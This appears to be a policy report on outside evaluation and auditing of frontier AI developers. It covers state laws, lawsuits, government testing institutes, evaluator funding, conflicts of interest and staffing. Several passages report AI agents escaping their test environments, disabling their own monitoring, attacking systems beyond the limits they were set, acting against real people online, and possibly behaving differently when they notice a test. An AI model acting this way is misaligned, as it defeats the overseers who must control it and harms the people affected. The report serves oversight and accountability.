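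The two laws regulate audits that developers can decline to buy, so they will probably matter most if California later makes audits compulsory. The state would then have a register, criteria for choosing auditors, and rules on conflicts of interest.

### Why the developers supported California's bills

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the California bills, and may have done so out of self-interest. Both were preparing to bring in outside evaluators, and a favourable report is more convincing if the state has recognised its author. SB 813 could also make such a report useful in court. The laws also put very little burden on the companies, since neither requires a developer to show an auditor anything.

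A sceptic could therefore argue that the two companies were backing a voluntary system to reduce the pressure for a compulsory one. Both have called for a federal law requiring outside evaluation of frontier models, which counts against this. But they could sincerely want a federal requirement and still prefer that California not add its own. Their response to a California bill modelled on SB 315 would be much better evidence of their motives.

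### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to get information from OpenAI before he sued. He subpoenaed the company at the end of September as part of a broad inquiry into its security incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the Hugging Face attack.

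The state's complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), dismissed much of what Bonta received as public information and "self-serving blog posts". The rest was a few dozen of OpenAI's messages to outsiders, with parts blacked out. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. But it had not answered "detailed questions" about those incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and Bonta's office said the known attacks might be only "the tip of the iceberg".

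The suit, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misbehaving models and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It pointed to its own technical report and to the independent report it had published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

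The independent report does little to answer this suit, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is the main subject of the state's case. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment.

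The state could use a lawsuit to obtain evidence that OpenAI kept outside the investigators' scope. Each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. This would give the state much more power than METR has had at OpenAI. But the public might see little of the evidence before a trial, because courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential. A settlement could also end the case before it got that far.

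The penalties are less threatening than the orders a judge could make. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

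Such an order could in principle require outside monitoring. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company meets conditions that include third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not dismiss the overseer the way it could dismiss an evaluator it had invited in, but the order would bind no other company.

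### Whether lawsuits make companies more open

Lawsuits may also discourage companies from letting evaluators write down what they find. The state's case depends partly on what OpenAI knew before the attack. If an evaluator had written in June that agents could escape the test environment, the state could use that as evidence that OpenAI had been warned. A cautious lawyer might prefer to hear such findings in a meeting, or try to arrange the evaluation as confidential legal advice, which could keep it out of court and away from the public.

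This is an inference about how lawyers are likely to behave, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's lawyers have restricted an evaluator for this reason. But the suit shows how a company's own disclosures can be used against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited both OpenAI's admission that its internal agents could disable their monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

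OpenAI published both of these after receiving the subpoena, so the threat of legal action did not stop it from disclosing failures. It also announced its four embedded assessments on the day of the suit, though it must have negotiated them earlier. The better test will be whether the assessors' 2027 reports are as candid about failures as these disclosures were, and whether OpenAI asks for more redactions than the assessors expected.

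Lawsuits are probably better at uncovering past failures than at giving evaluators regular access. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to commission outside work that makes it look careful, but also to avoid work that might prove it was careless. An audit law can reduce the incentive to avoid such work by requiring a written report. In Illinois, a developer's lawyers will be able to restrict the auditor's notes and redact the published report, but the auditor must still put every material deviation in writing.

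## Government testers in the United States, Britain and the European Union

A government can also test AI models itself instead of making companies hire an auditor. The United States and Britain have done so since 2024 with the companies' permission, and the companies have given them unreleased models with safeguards switched off. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the legal power to demand access, but by early December there was no public sign that it had done so. Unlike private evaluators, government testers can draw on state secrets. But METR, a private evaluator, can see more of how Anthropic works than any government is known to have seen of an AI company.

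### The American center and its agreements

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. By the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

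The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a move away from regulation imposed in the name of national security. But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center's main work hardly changed. It still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

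In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow classified testing, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

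Access to a model without safeguards matters because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. If a public chatbot declines to answer a question about a nerve agent, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered correctly. A version without safeguards would answer, and a government chemist could check the answer against classified research. METR could perhaps obtain the same version, but it could not obtain the classified research.

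The agreements are voluntary, and NIST's announcement does not mention any power to delay a release or duty to publish results. The center is also small and vulnerable to political pressure. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares to take the job. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that Fall, his successor, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

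By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its evaluations. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cited two unnamed former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

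Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that closer ties could bring the center more money and influence. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have no way to notice as long as the center publishes nothing.

### What became of the Scale AI arrangement

In February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI as the first private evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale mainly supplies training data to AI developers. Scale announced that it and the institute would develop tests together. A developer of any size could then have Scale test its model once and choose to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Scale argued that this would save governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

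The plan resembled the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers, so it could have shown Congress how such a system performs in practice.

About 20 months later, on 28 October 2026, Scale published the partnership's first benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the arrangement as a cooperative research agreement, which lets the government and a company do research together. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. Accuracy was generally about 50 per cent, and the best model reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was potentially dangerous.

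This research is useful, but it is not the testing service that Scale announced. There is no public record of a developer bringing Scale an unreleased model to evaluate on the government's behalf. Scale told FedScoop that it could not share details of its other work with the center, so some testing may have happened privately.

Developers had little reason to use the service. OpenAI and Anthropic already had direct agreements with the institute, and a smaller company could skip the test without penalty. The institute's authorisation gave Scale no right of access, and a developer that took the test could have kept a bad result from the government.

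The FRONTIER Act's compulsory terms would fix these weaknesses. The Scale arrangement is therefore poor evidence that licensed verifiers would fail, but it shows that official recognition alone does not produce evaluations. It also raises doubts about the bill's timetable, because the partnership took 20 months to publish one chemistry test, and a verifier would have to judge a company's safeguards against every kind of catastrophe.

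### How Britain gets access without a law

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No British law requires a company to show it a model. AISI relies on voluntary arrangements, and its published index of its work lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small company's network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI warned that the network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The model's performance was also still improving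 when it reached AISI's computing limit, so the test may not have shown the best it could do.

AISI's account describes many long runs of the model but mentions no access to its weights or to Anthropic's internal records. AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are better evidence of deep access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra before its public release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous activity) switched off. AISI could also read at least some of Astra's reasoning.

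Astra completed an attack on software outside the limits AISI had set in 29.2 per cent of the simulation runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the classifiers had been on, they might have stopped the attacks, and AISI would have learned more about the classifiers than about what the model would try without them. Access to the model could not remove another problem AISI raised, that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

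On 1 December, AISI published further tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had again disabled the cyber safeguards. AISI also disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more access to the network at the start than it had intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

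OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public did not see the results until two weeks after the model went on sale. The prime minister received them shortly before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI can inform a company and the government early, but there is no sign that it can delay a release. The detailed terms of its testing do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a company may remove anything from AISI's reports.

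AISI has had access to frontier AI companies' internal monitors as well as their models. In July 2026 it described how its staff had attacked those monitors to find weaknesses. METR and Redwood did something similar at OpenAI that summer, so public and private testers are already doing some of the same work.

Testing models without safeguards has also caused trouble. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in ten of the 122 runs of one of its cybersecurity tests. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and has since tightened its security. It ran the tests it published in December without internet access.

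AISI deserves credit for publishing this, but the incident gives companies good reason to be careful about who receives a model without safeguards. A small nonprofit would need similar security before a company could responsibly give it such a model.

### Why companies give governments this access

Government testers can offer companies expertise. Microsoft said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security knowledge complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. AISI consults the National Cyber Security Centre when designing its harder simulations. The centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and defends British networks against hostile states. A company's own staff cannot easily get that kind of advice elsewhere.

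Companies can also use the results to repair their safeguards. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. AISI had worked with companies on such safeguards, though the companies might have made much of this progress without its help.

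A government does not compete with the companies it tests, and its usual questions are less awkward for them than METR's. AISI mostly asks what a model can do. A finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may worry the public, but it also confirms that the company has a powerful product. The company gets no such benefit from a finding that its managers ignored a safety warning.

Companies probably also want to avoid stricter oversight. The day before the American center announced its new agreements, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering compulsory review of models before release. A company that already cooperates can argue that compulsion is unnecessary. It also has reason to stay on good terms with a government that can regulate it or stop buying its products.

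Government testing can become awkward when the government is in dispute with the company being tested, as it was with Anthropic in 2026. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while lawsuits over the dispute continued. It is encouraging that the agreement survived, but a private evaluator could not have put the company under this kind of pressure.

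### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act rules on general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind products like ChatGPT, without relying on companies' goodwill. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the Commission can, through its AI Office, demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures.

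Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the Union. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. A private evaluator could therefore work under the Commission's authority, whereas Scale never had comparable authority in the United States.

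The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The largest fine under Illinois's new audit law is $3 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it.

The Act's main gap is internal deployment. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it may not cover a model that only a company's own engineers use. If it does not, the Commission would have trouble examining the systems that METR assessed in its joint pilot.

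Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has a different weakness: it depends on companies' own definitions of safety and cannot see the decisions behind them, such as when to stop testing. AISI's results with Mythos Preview show that a company that stopped after using little computing would have found the model much less capable, even if it reported its tests accurately. Lena proposes a public classification of such decisions, so that companies would have to disclose them but could still make them as they chose.

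### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that year, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission warned them to expect stricter checks.

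The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that could pose systemic risks. Its signatories promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate such models, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment.
- The company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

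The exception for a failed search could remove much of the rule's effect. Evaluators are so scarce that a company could advertise for a month, find every good one busy, and release its model without an outside evaluation. The exception is understandable, because without it the shortage would block releases, but it gives companies little reason to help end the shortage.

The AI Office is still deciding who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which experts from 19 organisations discussed a scoring system for evaluators. The AI Office wants evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. This is the right aim, but a strict scoring system would also shrink the pool of evaluators, making it easier for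 companies to use the exception for those that cannot find one. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a list of qualified evaluators with time available.

No developer or evaluator is known to have published an evaluation that it described as done under the Code. Some may still have been done, because signatories describe their outside testing in reports to the AI Office and need not publish those reports in full. A company could also cite work that METR or Apollo Research did for other reasons.

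The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop for January 2027 on giving independent evaluators employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents. The Commission asks what evaluators should see, who should settle disputes about scope, and when a company may redact or delay a report. At least in Europe, clear answers from the AI Office would weaken OpenAI's excuse that no standards exist for such work. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put the EU's own safety teams inside frontier developers.

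### The three systems compared

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Voluntary arrangements with companies | The AI Act, backed by fines |
| Deepest access known | Unreleased models with safeguards removed; classified testing allowed | Pre-release models with cyber safeguards off; companies' internal monitors | None reported; the law allows access to source code |
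| Publication | Had stopped by August 2026 | Frequent, including results that embarrass companies | No evaluation published |
| Exposure to a change of government | High | Moderate | Low, but the Commission can choose not to act |

The American center lost two directors and stopped publishing within a single presidency, which shows how quickly a government can weaken a tester it controls. In May the center had no permanent basis in law, and in June a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect the center's findings only if it also required publication and limited the president's control over the director.

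AISI has been more stable. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning power in 2024, though it changed "Safety" in the name to "Security". Ministers could still close it or cut its budget without new legislation, and any company could stop cooperating. The Commission's powers would be much harder to remove, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree. But using those powers is a political choice, and American companies and officials have strong reasons to lobby against it.

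So far governments have mostly supported private evaluators instead of replacing them. AISI and Irregular studied how larger computing budgets affect cyber tests, and AISI gives away much of its testing software. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Better methods could let a company open more of its systems to a private evaluator without revealing its secrets. In Europe, the Code relies on outside evaluators for much of the work, and the AI Office would check whether they were good enough.

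## Whether the evaluators have the money, staff and independence

Europe's Code of Practice excuses a company from outside evaluation if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the White House accord, six companies are each due to hire an auditor by the end of December. Both arrangements rely on a small group of organisations that had little money until recently and still have few staff. Donors have since made METR much richer, but hiring staff takes longer than raising money. Each company also still picks its own evaluator.

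### Evaluators that live on donations

METR, a nonprofit, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compares this with METR's total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but METR can now easily afford to refuse payment from the companies it assesses. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

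Transluce, which is examining OpenAI's alignment tests, is also a nonprofit and takes no payment for that work. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, is a nonprofit too. Fortune reported at its launch in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. AVERI mainly develops and promotes auditing, so it adds few people who can carry out audits.

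An evaluator funded by donations can publish an unwelcome report without losing a client, but its donors may turn to another cause. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to fund a large system of evaluators.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Apollo Research started in 2023 under the sponsorship of a charity, Rethink Priorities. It now advertises a commercial monitoring product, Watcher, on the same website as its research. This could create a conflict of interest, because one of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to judge whether the company could detect the reasoning of a model that was working against it. Apollo could end up assessing its own product if OpenAI bought Watcher, and a finding that OpenAI's monitoring was weak might look like a sales pitch if it didn't. No frontier developer is known to be a customer, and Apollo could deal with most of the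 problem by stating in its reports whether the developer it assessed is one.

Vals AI is a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect a return, so it will need paying customers, but its work is closer to comparing products than to investigating a company's safety practices.

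Goodfire, the interpretability firm working with OpenAI, has financial ties to two developers. Anthropic took part in its 2025 funding round. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A firm that could sell itself to its client for billions has a reason to stay on good terms with that client. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it would be more valuable on its own, which counts in its favour. The conflict also matters less because few people will rely on Goodfire as a check on OpenAI.

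Accenture's conflict of interest is more serious. Anthropic pays Accenture's AI business, Faculty, for its work as an embedded evaluator. The Straits Times reports that Accenture and Anthropic also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two companies already run a joint business group that helps Accenture's corporate clients adopt Claude. Faculty's staff would know, without anyone at Anthropic telling them, that if they reported Claude was unsafe, some of those clients might cancel projects and Accenture would lose consulting fees.

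Anthropic has been fairly open about the problem. It said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Unlike the nonprofits, Accenture also has a workforce of hundreds of thousands from which to build a team. Anthropic could make Faculty's findings more convincing by letting an evaluator with no commercial ties repeat some of the tests.

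### Shared donors and former colleagues

An evaluator that refuses a company's money may still have other ties to it. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators. Staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser at Transluce.

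Dattani also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. Fortune listed the company among AVERI's donors, along with Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. AVERI had also accepted donations from current and former employees of AI companies, but not from executives.

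David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but it does not rule out funding from investors who hold no position at an AI company. Evaluators could help readers judge such ties by listing their large donors and any stakes those donors hold in AI developers.

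Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity linked to BP and Shell funded the inspectors of oil companies. He also quotes METR's rule for staff conflicts of interest, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Some reasonable outsiders probably would, but Bak-Coleman shows only that the organisations are connected. He doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, and METR criticised Anthropic's reports in May and November.

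Many of the donors give money because they fear a catastrophe, so an evaluator they fund might be more tempted to exaggerate a danger than to hide one. Jaan Tallinn, for example, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to suspend the development of artificial general intelligence, as SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reports. Readers can best guard against bias in either direction by checking the evidence, which redactions make harder.

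Evaluators would find it hard to do without former employees of AI companies because, as an article in Fortune (2026) points out, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. A rule against hiring from them would exclude many of the people who know where problems are likely to be. Evaluators could instead require recruits to sell their shares in their old employers, and keep them off evaluations of those companies for a year or two.

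### How many people the work would take

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. If each of the accord's six signatories needed a team of that size for each of three risks (loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), and evaluators were barred from working at two companies at once, as the developers have proposed, the work would take 108 people.

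| Coverage | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|
| One risk at one company | 6 |
| One risk at all six companies | 36 |
| Three risks at all six companies | 108 |
| The same, if evaluators must spend a year away after every two years inside | 162 |

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, Vals AI has about 30, and AVERI planned for 14. That is fewer than 95 people in total, many of whom manage, raise money, write software or do other research. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have 12 people between them, a ninth of the 108. Other evaluators would narrow the gap, and Accenture could perhaps close much of it, but that would mean relying on a firm with strong commercial ties to one developer.

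The estimate is rough. Nvidia might need fewer people because it mainly makes chips, and six people could easily be too few to cover one risk at a company as large as Google. But even if the true number were half the estimate, the field could not supply that many people quickly. Kevin Werbach, who heads an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the system of evaluators is "not robust enough right now."

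Money is a smaller obstacle. AVERI's planned budget is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 108 evaluators would cost about $50 million a year, not counting the large amounts of computing that developers usually provide. METR's new funding commitments would cover this for about 17 months. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year.

Bank supervision gives some idea of what a mature system looks like. In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from another federal regulator were embedded at JPMorgan Chase. That one bank had about as many resident examiners as the estimate allows for six AI companies.

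However, JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 2,400. A developer with 5,000 employees and 18 evaluators would have one for every 280, so the teams in the estimate are not small relative to the companies. But even with legal powers and established procedures, which AI evaluators lack, JPMorgan's examiners failed to stop trades in London that lost the bank more than $6 billion that year. Hiring enough AI evaluators would therefore solve only part of the problem.

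### The open letter on independence

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how companies should treat embedded evaluators. More than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it appeared. By mid-October there were more than 200, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for five things:

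- Evaluators control their reports and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each company lets in several organisations with different expertise, which may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
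- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a finding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories included the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and AVERI, who signed in a personal capacity. Some of them run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this kind of work, so they stand to gain from the rule against evaluators doing other business with a developer. The rule is still a good one, and accountants follow similar restrictions on selling other services to companies they audit.

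The letter is weaker on funding and confidentiality. It does not forbid developers to pay their evaluators, so a firm that earned most of its income from one developer could meet the minimum conditions. Those conditions also do not specifically exclude donors with a stake in the company being assessed, although evaluators would have to disclose and reduce such conflicts. The exception for intellectual property could also be very wide. Anthropic could argue that it covers most of the evidence the company removed from METR's November assessment.

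No frontier developer is known to have accepted or rejected the five conditions as a set. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had welcomed embedded evaluators before the letter came out, though Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. On the day of the letter, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no agreed standard of access.

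OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Under these, as in the letter, assessors would disclose their methods and conflicts and control their findings, but the two sides would also agree on scope and access before any testing. In the agreements that followed, METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to the letter on access and redactions, but OpenAI's programme does not come close on private conversations, because OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may talk to.

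### The companies' secrets

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes developers' fear that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival. Developers already run this risk with their own researchers, who often leave for competitors, and California, where most developers are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. But the fear is worth taking seriously, because an evaluator may see the weaknesses of several companies one after another, which few employees do.

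A stranger might also steal the secrets from the evaluator. METR (2026) describes in detail its two security incidents this year, both of which began with ordinary mistakes. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that an AI had written. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models.

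METR was slow to notice because its normal tests also use a lot of computing and produce many errors. The developer had given METR the credits free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it. METR's ordinary controls are strict. For example, METR says that only approved programs can run on its computers and that researchers can see only the transcripts they are authorised to see. Those controls did not help in March because the server belonged to the researcher.

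The second incident should worry developers more. METR accidentally exposed a database through the website where it publishes transcripts. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the same entry point in May, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything private.

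METR deserves credit for publishing all this. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring. A much smaller evaluator could struggle to pay for these measures, which is one reason a field of many tiny organisations might not work. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reduced the danger by letting evaluators use company devices and offices. This protects the secrets better but makes evaluators more dependent on the companies they are assessing.

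### Who picks the auditor

The open letter leaves each company free to choose its evaluators. Suppose a company has ten serious weaknesses, and it can hire a strict auditor who would find eight or a lenient one who would find three. If it mainly wants a reassuring report, it will hire the lenient one, and its customers, who see only the report, may conclude that it has few problems. If enough companies do this, strict auditors will lose work or become less strict, even if nobody offers a bribe.

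Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Unpaid evaluators face a similar pressure, because a company can invite back those who gave it the least trouble. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

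The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study of factories in India by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI companies choose theirs.

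The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, randomly selecting 233 for a new system and leaving 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

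Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many wrote down readings just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

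In Gujarat, the existing auditors became more honest when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. A central fund could have the same effect on commercial AI evaluators, and Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for developers to pay into one. The fund would help less with METR, which takes no fees but needs access, so someone other than the company would also have to decide which evaluators get access.

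Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI evaluator can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a computer, but has no instrument for measuring whether the model would deceive its developer, and no agreed limit on that risk. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions, so it would be difficult to pay them for accuracy.

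Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only two organisations could assess a company's defences against biological weapons, and one had just worked for the company's main rival, only one would be left to assign. The White House accord has no penalty comparable to the Gujarat regulator's power to close a plant, which gave the worst polluters a strong reason to respond to an honest report.

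There is also no good reason to expect an improvement as large as Gujarat's. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the trial did not isolate the effect of random assignment. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results, so there may be much less dishonesty to correct. Checking a random sample of their work would still be worthwhile, and would take far fewer people than sending a second full team to every company.

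## Which intermediate steps have been proposed, and which need a law

Evaluators and researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen outside evaluation without waiting for Congress. A single company can promise an evaluator private interviews with its staff, or limit in advance what it may redact. A standard contract or a shared fund would require several companies or evaluators to agree. Forcing an unwilling company to admit evaluators, or penalising it for failing an assessment, would require a law.

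### Four proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, pose seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start. They compare several answers to each and recommend that developers begin now with these:

| Question | Recommended starting point |
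|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | The monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models are aligned |
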